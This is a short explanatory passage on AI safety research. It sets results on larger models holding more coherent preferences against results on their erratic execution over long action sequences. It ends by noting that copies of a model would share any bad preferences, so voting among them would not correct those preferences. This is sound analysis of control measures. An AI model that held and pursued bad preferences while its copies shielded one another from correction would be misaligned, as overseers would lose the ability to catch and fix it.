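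Other research has found that larger models are more coherent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and larger models' choices fitted a single scale of values more closely. The two results are compatible. Choosing between two outcomes can take one step, while bringing one about may take hundreds, and Hägele and colleagues found that models became less consistent over longer sequences. A model could therefore have consistent preferences and still carry out its plans erratically. Copies of the model would share any bad preferences, so a vote among them would not correct those preferences.
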